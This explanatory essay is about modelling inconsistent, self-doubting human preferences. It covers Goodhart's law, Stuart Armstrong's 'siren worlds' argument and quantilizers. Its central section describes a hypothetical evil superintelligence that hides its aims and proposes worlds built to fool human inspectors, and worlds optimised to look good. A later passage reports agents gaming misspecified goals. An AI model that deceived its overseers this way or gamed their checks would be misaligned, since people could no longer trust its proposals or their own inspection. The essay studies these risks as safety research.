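# Siren worlds, and how to model the preferences of people who are inconsistent and distrust their own judgement

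## What is the problem, and which ideas does it rest on?

A model of a person's preferences describes what that person wants, exactly enough for someone else, or a machine, to act on. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers build such models, and the standard ones assume that a person's preferences are consistent. Real people contradict themselves, have opinions about their contradictions, and doubt their own judgement without knowing how much to doubt it. Errors in the model matter most when someone uses it to pick the best of a vast number of possible futures, because the search may find a siren world, a future that looks irresistibly good on inspection but has terrible hidden features.

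In an invented example, Ruth has a free evening. She would rather write than see friends, and would rather see friends than scroll on her phone. But when her manuscript is open and her phone is next to it, she would rather scroll than write. She dislikes that last preference but half expects to give in to it tonight.

Ruth's three preferences are inconsistent because they form a circle, called a preference cycle. She thinks the preference for the phone is the one at fault. Philosophers call this a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. She also distrusts her own judgement, because she knows it can fail when the phone is near. But "half expects" is a guess, and she may be wrong about how often her judgement fails, when it fails, or in which direction.

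Each of these features can occur without the others. Someone could have circular preferences like Ruth's for years without noticing, or notice and not mind. A smoker may consistently prefer smoking and still wish not to have that preference. A juror may have a settled, consistent view of a case and still doubt it. So a method that removes the circularity does not by itself resolve the smoker's wish or the juror's doubt.

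### Orderings, utilities and cycles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent rates X above Y. A preference ordering uses such comparisons to rank a set of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. A diner who ranks soup above salad and salad above bread has an ordering of three starters. An ordering must be complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. It must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The diner would break transitivity by then picking bread over soup.

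A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Soup 3, salad 2, bread 1 would do for the diner, and so would 50, 7 and 1, because so far only the order counts. (The gaps between the numbers start to matter once the diner has to choose between gambles.)

No such rule exists for Ruth. Write *u* for the utility function. Her three preferences require

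*u*(writing) > *u*(friends) > *u*(phone) > *u*(writing),

and so the number for writing would have to be larger than itself. Choosing the numbers more cleverly doesn't help, since the trouble lies in the order and has nothing to do with size. Any numerical treatment of the cycle has to change one of the comparisons or relax the definition.

Preferences can form a cycle for understandable reasons, so Ruth is not necessarily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone might prefer the first box to the second because of its red ball, the second to the third because of its green ball, and the third to the first because of its blue ball. Each preference makes sense, but together they form a cycle. Ruth may similarly prefer writing to seeing friends because she would achieve more,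 seeing friends to using her phone because it is warmer, and using her phone to writing because it takes less effort.

Some apparent cycles also disappear when the options are described in more detail. If Ruth prefers the phone only when exhausted, then "writing while fresh" and "writing while exhausted" are different options, and she may be consistent about both. But any behaviour looks consistent if the options are described finely enough, so calling Ruth inconsistent requires a judgement about which differences between two evenings matter to her.

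### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts to offer: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers each higher rank to the one just below it, since the prestige outweighs a small loss of pay, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, since that difference in pay is large. The candidate starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, then $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

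The money pump works only if money can be combined with the options and the person will pay some amount for each swap, however much they have already paid. Its main limit is that it works only on a person who fails to look ahead.

Suppose the candidate knows all three offers in advance and, for simplicity, only the last one costs money. Reasoning backwards, they see that at the last offer they would pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the associate post at the second offer would therefore leave them with the full professorship minus some money, and they prefer the assistant post to that. So they take the first swap, refuse the second, and pay nothing.

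Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer by rearranging the offers. The candidate may first pay a small fee to keep the full professorship, which ends the trading. If they refuse, they may swap it for the associate post, which also ends the trading. If they refuse that too, they may swap it for the assistant post. Looking ahead now leads the candidate to pay the fee. They would take the assistant post at the last offer, so at the second they would take the associate post, which they like better. The first offer is therefore a choice between the associate post and the full professorship less the fee. They choose the professorship and pay the fee, though they could have kept the post for free by refusing every offer.

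This is a good argument against cycles in an agent who meets two conditions. Their preferences must stay fixed throughout, and they must remain rational, and trust their own future rationality, at every point that rational choices lead to. Ruth, as described, fails the second condition. She can't reason back from what she will do at eleven o'clock, because she is unsure what that will be. Even if the argument applied to her, it would show only that she should drop at least one of the preferences in the cycle. It gives her no reason to drop the phone preference and keep the other two. Her reason for that is her opinion about the cycle, which isn't part of the argument.

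### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something a person measures in place of what they care about. Suppose Ruth wants to write a good novel and counts the words she writes each evening. The count is a decent guide while she only glances at it, but once she sets herself a target of a thousand words a night, she starts to pad her writing to reach it.

This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once the measure is optimised. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar general form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

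*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that the slogan covers. The simplest is statistical. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, then selecting the highest scores selects for large errors as well as merit. If merit and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally widely, an option that scores ten points above average on the proxy is, on average, only five points above average in merit. This happens with any inexact measure, but it is fairly benign, since the top scorer is still better than average.

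The other mechanisms can be worse. Selecting for extreme scores can produce cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, just as a wind gauge misreads winds stronger than it was designed for. Interfering with the measure can break its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without the pupils learning any more. Someone with different aims can also exploit the measure. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

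The harm from an imperfect proxy depends on how strongly an agent optimises it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a strong version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes, and an agent that understands its environment very well maximises a fixed proxy for them. Under their conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true preferences. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and an agent of suitably limited ability produces good results. The theorem is only as worrying as its conditions are realistic, but it makes precise why a proxy can work well for years and then fail badly when a better optimiser maximises it.

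### Learning values and adding them up

If nobody can write down what people want, a machine may be able to work it out. Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, statements or approval, so that a system can act on it. A film service does this in a small way when it guesses a subscriber's taste from viewing history. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version, which aims for a utility function that captures what humans care about and is good enough for a system to pursue more capably than people can.

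The usual methods infer preferences from behaviour, so they need an assumption about how the two are related. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that they commonly assume people act effectively to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out how easily this goes wrong even for films, since a subscriber may try a range of genres before finding out that they like thrillers. Ruth's case is harder because she isn't exploring. A system that watched her late at night would record her using her phone again and again, and conclude that she loves it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), an early statement of the difficulty, asked how a system could act as its operators intend when they have poor introspective access to their own goals. Asking Ruth is better than watching her,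 but her answer is still limited by how well she knows what she wants.

The obvious way to combine these judgements is naive preference aggregation, which takes a person's or a group's judgements at face value, adds them up and chooses the option with the highest total. Nobody can overrule anybody else about what they want, and the method works fine for five colleagues choosing a restaurant.

It works badly for Ruth. Suppose she rates her options out of ten on Sunday morning and again that night with the phone in her hand.

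| | Morning | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Friends | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Phone | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The phone wins. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the rating Ruth disowns the same weight as the one she endorses. She could have warned anyone who asked that her night-time ratings would be unreliable, but the calculation doesn't take that into account.

A group's preferences can also form a cycle, even when every member is consistent. Suppose three housemates rank a concert, a dinner and a film. Ann's order is concert, dinner, film; Ben's is dinner, film, concert; Cal's is film, concert, dinner. Two of the three prefer the concert to the dinner, two prefer the dinner to the film, and two prefer the film to the concert. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it has the same structure as the ornament boxes. Awarding two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't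 pick a winner either, because every option gets three points.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

The standard example of someone who expects their own judgement to fail and plans around it is Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin), in Homer's *The Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns him about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of earlier listeners. Ulysses wants to hear the song and live, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he does beg, two of the crew add more rope.

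The philosopher Jon Elster made the episode a standard example in the theory of rational choice with his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2009) to a later volume, Elster describes the title essay as a discussion of precommitment, or self-binding. People precommit by removing some of their future options when that is easier than resisting them later. Ruth, for example, could leave her phone with a neighbour. O'Leary (1987), in *The odyssey of Jon Elster*, calls this Elster's model of imperfectly rational behaviour, a precaution against a predictable weakness of will.

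Weakness of will is only one of the things Ulysses might fear. Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) retells the story with a Ulysses who is walking home past a bar called the Sirens. He might go in while still thinking it a mistake, which would be weakness of will. Or his preferences might change, so that he goes in thinking it the best thing to do. In that case he has grounds to commit himself beforehand only if he also doubts that he will be weighing the reasons properly by then. Verbeek contrasts him with an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repellent but can see that in a few years he won't. The boy has no reason to distrust this change, so he would be silly to take a vow. Verbeek's Ulysses does have doubts about his later judgement, but he accepts that it could be right and the evening in the bar might really be better.

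It is still unclear how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, a question Pelc (2026) puts to graduate students in *Ulysses Unbound*. The Ulysses straining at the ropes can give reasons, because Homer's Sirens offer him knowledge as well as pleasure. They promise that he will go on his way "a wiser man", and the Dickinson College Commentaries stress this lure of special knowledge. Giving in would therefore feel to him a lot like learning something.

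The crew can ignore Ulysses because Circe has told them, through him, where his judgement will fail and in which direction, and they can untie him once the song is out of earshot. Ruth has no such warning, so she has to estimate when she is unreliable using the same judgement that she doubts.

Siren worlds and self-distrust are part of the same problem because a siren world is dangerous only to people who trust their own inspection of it too much. If a model of their preferences leaves out when and how far their judgement can be trusted, it will count their delight in such a world as evidence that the world is good.

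## What is a siren world, and how does the argument for it run?

The idea of a siren world came out of an attempt to define what people value without listing it. A designer writes down a method for finding out what is good and tells an AI to pursue whatever the method would produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) worked out an exact version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

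*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes the method in two steps. The first is to make a mathematical model of one person's brain, and the second is to specify an environment in which that brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The utility function *U* is whatever the brain comes up with. Nobody could calculate *U* directly, but it is still well defined, just as the number of primes below some enormous number is definite even if nobody has counted them. An AI could estimate where the centuries of thought would lead without running them, as mathematicians estimate the number of primes.

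Christiano claimed only that this goal is precise and does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises two difficulties. First, whoever builds the model has to make ethical choices, such as whether the simulated person ever gets hungry, since hunger makes people less charitable but also helps them understand suffering. Second, the brain might settle on a function that is only close to the right one. Goodhart's law would then apply, and an AI that optimised that function could produce a very different world.

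In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) considers an idea from Christiano's proposal, an unrestricted search through possible futures with a person judging the results. Armstrong argues that such a search is dangerous whatever standards the person applies.

### A designer who can only make proposals

Armstrong's argument starts with a superintelligent AI that is evil and has hidden the fact. Its makers have restricted it to designing future worlds and showing them to people, along with a plan for bringing each one about. It has to do this honestly. If people approve of a world, the plan makes it real, exactly as designed. The AI can therefore do harm only through its choice of which worlds to propose.

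The AI would propose a siren world. It would fill this world with flashing colours if they could hack the human mind, but Armstrong finds slower manipulation more believable. At first the world looks complicated, wrong and rather frightening, but something about it makes the inspector want to look closer. A closer look seems to confirm their ideas about what makes life worthwhile, including some they had only half formed. Every doubt turns into new evidence that the AI understands their values. Like Homer's Ulysses, the inspector feels that they are learning something. The world's suffering is hidden at a level of detail that no human mind will ever reach. Armstrong suggests that readers who think they would be immune imagine someone else falling for it.

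The designer can exploit the fact that the inspector can't look at everything. Armstrong uses the term "inspection criteria" for everything a person would bring to the judgement: their values, the questions they would ask, how they would follow up a first impression, the measures they would use to summarise what they saw, and any clever plan for finding out what was really going on. These criteria are far simpler than a universe, so a large universe can meet them and still have room for a great deal of misery. The designer looks for a world that meets the criteria while containing as much misery as possible.

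Simple arithmetic shows how much an inspector can miss. Suppose describing a world takes a million yes-or-no facts, and the inspector can ask a thousand yes-or-no questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible worlds but at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, so on average each set of answers fits at least 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ worlds. This doesn't prove that any of those worlds is terrible, because worlds with the same answers would be equally good if the questions covered everything that matters. Armstrong allows for this but points out that anyone with criteria that good would already have solved the problem of specifying human values.

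A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that looking can also be dangerous in itself. The inspector might view a random spot on the Earth's surface and see a billboard with a very persuasive argument for building some harmful machine. They might then build it, whichever world they had meant to choose.

### Taking the designer away

The evil AI is there only to show that siren worlds are possible. Any siren world it could design is among the possible worlds whether or not the AI exists, just as a library of all possible letters would contain a con artist's most effective letter even if there had never been any con artists. So a person who searched every possible future for the one that looked best would eventually come across siren worlds, even with nobody trying to deceive them. Armstrong thinks a siren world would draw them in if they took the time to inspect it.

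The same search would also find genuine eutopias, Armstrong's term for worlds that really are good, and there may be many more of these than siren worlds. It seems easier to be happy than to be miserable while convincingly pretending to be happy. A siren world has to contain both the terrible thing and the machinery for hiding it, so concealment adds complexity. A commenter made a similar point using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would generate something. A siren AI might need a longer program than a friendly one, because it has to understand people's values and also have the separate aim of seducing them.

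Armstrong agreed that siren worlds are rare, but replied that they are a threat because they score so highly, however few there are. In figures Armstrong made up for the discussion, one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, so there are 10²⁰ acceptable worlds for every deceptive one. Someone who picked one of these worlds at random would almost certainly be safe, but someone who searched them all for the highest score would not. Nobody knows the real proportions. Another commenter suggested that worlds run by an almost-friendly AI might be just as bad as sirens and much more common.

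### Marketing worlds

A search for the best-looking world can also go wrong when there is no hidden evil. It favours whatever impresses the inspector, so it tends to find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which do everything possible to impress and have no particular reason to be good. If the aim were to get people to show as much happiness as possible, wiring their mouths into smiles would be more reliable than making them happy. People in a genuine eutopia wouldn't keep announcing their happiness for the sake of possible observers.

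Armstrong illustrates this with a contest between two superintelligences, each in charge of a world. An outside observer will score both worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know. One world contains happy people who live as they like, and the other contains puppets whose controller can make them do anything or appear to feel anything without the observer noticing. The puppet world should win, because its controller can make the puppets do whatever the free people do and add anything else that would raise the score.

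If *V* is how good a world really is and *S* is its score on inspection, we can define the three kinds of world by what each one maximises or minimises.

| | Definition | On inspection | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren world | Lowest *V* among worlds with *S* high enough for approval | Irresistible | Terrible |
| Marketing world | Highest *S* | As impressive as possible | Uncertain, and perhaps terrible |
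| Genuine eutopia | Highest *V* | Good, but probably not the most impressive | Excellent |

Under this definition, a siren world need not rank first. A designer who wants to do harm has no reason to make a world more impressive than approval requires, unless doing so takes no extra effort or there are rival proposals to beat. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore firmer about marketing worlds. He concludes that, whatever the inspection criteria, the highest-ranked worlds will be marketing worlds, and possibly siren worlds. The part about marketing worlds is true by definition, so the claim that needs support is that the most impressive worlds are likely to be bad.

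### Why extra checks become extra targets

More careful inspection does not solve the problem. Suppose Ruth, the novelist with the phone, is judging futures, and a world with wonderful libraries has already fooled her. Next time she has a computer check the poverty statistics, sends in a program to look for hidden prisons, and then looks round for herself. The search will now return a world that has excellent statistics, gets past the prison program and charms Ruth. Armstrong calls this an epistemic version of Goodhart's law. The inspection criteria already include every check she would make, so she has no further check to catch what they miss.

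Extra checks rule out some bad worlds, and a check that no bad world could pass would solve the problem. One suggestion in the thread was to have the AI hand over its design in an open format, so that people or other AIs could find out whether the inhabitants were puppets. That would be better than a guided tour, but somebody would still have to understand the design, which would be about as complicated as the world it described.

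### How rare worlds come to dominate a search

An invented example shows how a very rare kind of world can dominate the top of a ranking. Suppose the true value *V* of ordinary worlds follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The inspector's score *S* is *V* plus an independent error with the same distribution. One world in a million is a siren, which always gets a top score. The table shows what the inspector would find among a billion worlds.

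| Worlds scoring above | Ordinary worlds | Sirens | Share that are sirens | Average *V* of the ordinary worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,300,000 | 1,000 | 0.04% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 8% | 3.2 |
| 7 | 370 | 1,000 | 73% | 3.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99% | 4.1 |

As the standard rises, fewer ordinary worlds meet it, while the number of sirens stays the same. The variances add, so the scores of ordinary worlds have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. A score of 4 is nearly three standard deviations above average and a score of 8 is nearly six, so ordinary worlds rarely reach 4 and almost never reach 8. An inspector who picks at random from the worlds above 8 is more than two thousand times as likely to get a siren as one who picks at random from the worlds above 4.

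How much this matters depends on how bad the sirens are. If each has a true value of −100, a random world above 4 is still worth about 2.2 on average, because sirens are so rare there, but one above 6 is worth about −5.

The last column of the table shows that without sirens, higher standards would keep improving the result, since random error alone produces only the benign form of Goodhart's law. All the danger in this example comes from the assumption that sirens exist and always score at the top. If they do, their rarity doesn't protect someone who insists on the highest scores, but the arithmetic is not evidence that they do.

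### Could anyone search whole universes?

One reader of Armstrong's post thought the search seemed like a fantasy, because nobody has the computing power to simulate universes and look through them. This reader couldn't see how to be "seduced by a siren that can't sing to me". Armstrong replied that Christiano's original write-up has the same problem. He added that people may one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve or reject it, which is closer to the story of the evil designer than to a search.

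Somebody else argued that an unrestricted search wouldn't find a siren world, or even a very good one, because there would be too many worlds to consider. They saw a more likely danger in an AI built to find worlds that people would rate highly, which would put far too much effort into appearances. The reply was that this describes a marketing world. Such an AI also makes the argument more realistic, because it could find impressive futures without listing every possible one, much as a chess program finds strong moves without going through every possible game.

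The reader who had doubted the search also wondered why anyone would use such an AI. If people can trust it, they could ask it to study human culture and explain what is good, and if they can't, they shouldn't let it explore futures for them. The reply in the thread was that this is another reason not to rely on an AI that is restricted but unfriendly. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help people who trust an AI by mistake, as the makers of Armstrong's evil AI do.

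### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied in the same thread that the 2012 proposal did not involve searching for good worlds. Its only brute-force searches were for formal descriptions of physics and of human brains. Christiano also saw no clear reason why the search process should be more powerful than the evaluation process if both are part of a hypothetical procedure for defining "good".

This second point is serious because a siren world can fool an inspector only if the search is much more powerful than the inspection. Hiding anything would be much harder if the evaluator had equally powerful tools and unlimited time. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, whereas an excellent evaluation essentially requires having already solved the problem of aligning an AI with human values. Christiano answered that when a hypothetical process defines "good", neither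 the search nor the evaluation presupposes an AI.

Christiano's correction seems right about the 2012 proposal, and Armstrong said that the proposal had only partly motivated his post, whose real subject was optimisation in general. But Armstrong's worry is hard to dismiss for systems that people might build. They can make a search more powerful by adding computers, but they have no equally simple way to improve their judgement of what the search finds. Whether centuries of reflection would be enough to make up the difference is a separate question.

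### Do good things come together?

A commenter who accepted the idea of siren worlds thought marketing worlds were implausible, because the things people value are connected. A society with a low abortion rate would probably also have fewer unwanted pregnancies, less sexually transmitted disease and less poverty, without anyone having to ask for them. Similarly, an engineer who wants a fast and efficient car will get an aerodynamic one, since making a brick-shaped car perform as well would take extra work.

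Armstrong replied that some worlds can have plenty of two good things even if the world with the most of one has little of the other. For example, the abortion rate is lowest in a world where nobody conceives or where there are no people. The commenter answered that one could ask for a low percentage of abortions among conceptions, in a liberal society with freely available birth control. That fixes it, but the commenter knew to add these conditions only because Armstrong had pointed out the problem. Another commenter noted that the car needn't be aerodynamic if the engineer can remove the air.

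The commenter's examples come from societies much like existing ones, and the connections may not hold at the extremes a powerful search would reach. Armstrong also expected being good to conflict directly with looking good. A marketing world would sacrifice real liberty whenever that improved the appearance of liberty or happiness, and the best way to control appearances is to control the inhabitants. The commenter thought liberty was an obvious thing to ask for, and that anyone who could build such an AI could surely explain liberty to it. Armstrong answered that an AI can understand liberty without having any motive to respect it.

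Another commenter asked why the highest-scoring world should be bad. The commenter argued that it probably isn't the best world, but that doesn't make it worse than an average one. If the score is people's best estimate of how good a world is, the top-scoring world still seems the best choice. Armstrong replied that making a world look good takes effort and energy that could have gone into making it good, just as the world with the most bananas is likely to have no apples.

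The reply is plausible if the search is powerful enough to put every available resource into raising the score. Without that competition for resources, the numerical example supports the commenter, since the ordinary worlds with the highest scores were also the best on average. A search can end in a bad world only if it can reach some siren worlds or if seeming good conflicts strongly enough with being good. Neither side in the thread had evidence about how strong that conflict would be.

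### Is this just overfitting?

The reader who doubted the search also suggested a plainer name for the problem, overfitting, which in machine learning means that a model matches its training examples very closely but does badly on anything new. Armstrong thought the two ideas were close, but objected that an overfitted model has learned random errors in its data, whereas a search that finds marketing worlds is fitting the wrong target, people's approval. Such a search might even need less data to produce a seductive world than a genuine eutopia.

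More examples usually reduce overfitting, because random errors tend to cancel out. But more examples of what people approve of would make a system better at winning their approval, including by exploiting their mistakes.

A last critic found the post a convoluted way of saying that people who maximise the wrong thing will get something they don't want. Much of it is Goodhart's law. A later commenter sorted the scenarios by Garrabrant's categories. The evil designer exploits the measure, while the worlds without a designer result from random error or extreme scores. But with an ordinary proxy, a person can usually see that something has gone wrong. Ruth can reread her padded chapters and realise that the word count misled her. If she chooses a future by inspecting it, a second look won't help her much, because the search has already found the world most likely to satisfy her.

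## Do weaker searches or more judges remove the danger?

If the most impressive world is the one to worry about, one precaution is to search less hard, as Armstrong proposes in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. People who can't improve their inspection criteria can still choose how much to rely on them.

### Settling for a good world

Armstrong suggests calling a world acceptable if an inspector would react with something like "yeah, that's pretty cool", then picking an acceptable world at random. This is a form of satisficing, which means choosing something good enough instead of the best. With the figures Armstrong made up, the random pick would go wrong about one time in 10²⁰.

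Another option is to take a random sample of worlds and choose the best one in it. The sample must be big enough to contain an acceptable world and small enough to be unlikely to contain a siren. With the same figures, Armstrong suggested searching 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds. A sample of 10¹⁰² would contain about a hundred acceptable worlds and have one chance in 10¹⁸ of containing a siren or marketing world.

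A commenter proposed stopping at the first acceptable world instead, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. It brings the risk back to one in 10²⁰, because a siren that beats every other world in a sample is no more likely than any other acceptable world to be found first.

At these frequencies, an enormous range of sample sizes is safe, being neither too small nor too large. The range is much narrower in the earlier numerical example, where one world in a million is a siren that always gets a top score. If each siren has a true value of −100, someone who picks the highest-scoring world from a random sample can expect the following.

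| Worlds in the sample | Chance that it contains a siren | Average *V* of the choice if it doesn't | Average *V* overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3.1 | −7 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.4 | −62 |

The best sample size is about two thousand, but it would be about thirty if sirens were a hundred times worse. So a limited search can work well, but choosing the limit requires some idea of how common and how bad sirens are.

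A weaker search also helps only if the worlds are sampled at random. One commenter compared the search to pressing a button that pays money but has a small chance of killing you. A few presses may be worth the risk, but the commenter argued that nobody should press at all if an AI can choose which worlds to show, because the first one might be a siren.

Armstrong also suggests searching only the futures that people could reach through a few real choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, such as which of 25 very different AIs to switch on together or which charities to support, lead to 2²⁵ futures, or about 33 million. A siren is unlikely to turn up by chance among so few futures. People are also much more likely to find an acceptable future here than among 33 million random worlds, because they picked these decisions for their importance.

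Armstrong's essential condition is that none of the AIs is trying to satisfy the inspection criteria. A commenter's example shows how hard that is to guarantee. Suppose one decision is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, which will use the money to build a powerful AI with a worthless goal. That AI will exist only if the inspector approves a future that contains it, so it has a reason to make its future look good. Half of the 33 million futures include buying the shares.

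### Is a lower standard safer?

Armstrong's advice implies that the higher people set their standards, the more likely they are to get a horrific world. The critic who asked why the top-scoring world should be bad found this hard to believe, because a lower standard lets in worse worlds as well as better ones. Even if score and true value are unrelated among acceptable worlds, the top scorer is on average as good as a random one.

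The statistics of ordinary error support the critic. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that when values and errors both follow bell curves, options with very high scores tend to combine moderate real value with moderate error, because an extreme amount of either is so improbable. If errors were unrelated to value and could be vastly larger than any difference in value, a top score would be almost entirely error. The world with that score would then be about average, so the search would be a waste of time but not a catastrophe.

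The critic also found a plausible unstated assumption that would make Armstrong's advice right. Perhaps a "random" acceptable world means one drawn according to how likely it is to come about. People bring about futures partly because they value them, so a sample of likely futures reflects human values in ways that the score may miss. A weaker search would then be safer because it relies more on this sampling and less on the score.

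But the sample might also be worse than Armstrong assumed. A commenter suggested that worlds run by almost-friendly AIs could be as bad as sirens and much more common, because an AI's makers are more likely to get its values slightly wrong than exactly right. Armstrong found this interesting but did not answer it.

In the numerical example, this objection defeats satisficing. If one world in a hundred is a siren, instead of one in a million, about 81% of the worlds that score above 4 are sirens. Picking at random from those worlds is worthwhile only if fewer than about one world in 20,000 is a siren. A small sample doesn't help either, because at a rate of one in a hundred, a single random world is worth −1 on average and the best of two is worth even less.

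### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor turned the idea of relying on a safe sample into an exact rule with a guarantee, called the quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the quantilizer as a way of making satisficing precise.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With *q* = 0.1 it picks from the top 10%. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser that can choose only among actions the person might take.

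The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the probability can make any given action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of an action, *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's probability, and *c*(*a*) any hidden cost that is never negative. Then

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*),

so the expected cost is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the person acted. Suppose a person would do something disastrous one time in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do it at most one time in ten thousand, however attractive the disaster looked, whereas a maximiser might do it every time.

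In the numerical example, picking at random from the worlds above 4 is the same as using a quantilizer with *q* of about 0.0023. Dividing one in a million by 0.0023 gives the 0.04% share of sirens found earlier.

A quantilizer also avoids a known problem with satisficing. A satisficing agent might decide that the easiest way to get a good enough result is to build a maximiser. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely do this if building one is very unlikely under the base distribution.

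The guarantee depends on how rare sirens are in the base distribution. If one world in a hundred there is a siren, the same bound allows the 81% that makes satisficing fail. The factor of 1/*q* can also multiply with each decision. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes ten decisions, a disastrous sequence of actions could become up to ten billion times as likely as it was for the person. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

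The guarantee also depends on how much better or worse actions can be than they look. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that quantilizers give the best guarantee when actions can be far worse than they look but only slightly better. If actions can be far better than they look but only slightly worse, either maximising or imitating the person gives a stronger guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation offers any guarantee. This is because a person's usual behaviour may include hidden benefits that make up for its hidden harms, and a quantilizer might discard the benefits and keep the harms. *When to use quantilization* describes this unlimited case as the realistic one for an AI acting freely in the world.

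Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple computer games, giving each agent a misleading goal. Maximisers exploited the goal every time. For example, one meant to hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward, so it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, where the successful version used the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. So the experiments support avoiding maximisation more than they support quantilizers in particular.

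### Describing the goal better

One critic of Armstrong's post was horrified by remedies that do the wrong thing less effectively. Armstrong's later work tries to better describe what the AI should do by telling it what people know about their own uncertainty.

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong starts with someone who knows only that the true value *V* differs from the score *S* by an unknown function *W*. If *W* is as likely to be any given function as its negative, the possibilities cancel out, and the best policy is still to maximise *S*.

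But people who worry about Goodhart's law know more than that. Suppose a factory is meant to make nails but measures its output in straight pieces of metal. The owner expects that maximising straight metal would be bad for nails, and so can rule out any *W* under which it would be good. The remaining possibilities don't cancel out, and maximising *S* is no longer best in general. A commenter objected that the agent might find another way to get a high score that this warning doesn't cover. The reply was that nobody can expect much from a single bit of information.

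*When Goodharting is optimal* lists further conditions an AI should meet so that people needn't worry unduly about Goodhart's law. It should consider many candidate utility functions and maximise their probability-weighted average, instead of maximising only the most likely one. The true function must be among the candidates, and its probability must not be reduced because it is complicated. The candidates should be on comparable scales, so that one that is very easy to satisfy doesn't dominate. The AI must also know about diminishing returns, since a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Armstrong thinks giving the true function a fair probability is the hardest condition to meet.

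In the numerical example, this approach weakens the search even without a rule about settling for less. An inspector who knows that one world in a million is a siren can calculate that a world scoring above 7 has a 73% chance of being one, and will choose a lower-scoring world. But an inspector who believes the rate is one in a million when it is actually one in a hundred will pick a world scoring above 4, which is probably a siren.

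In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong accepts that the problem always remains if the model leaves out something important. If an AI's target includes only economic output and human survival, no way of combining the two will make the AI give any weight to happiness.

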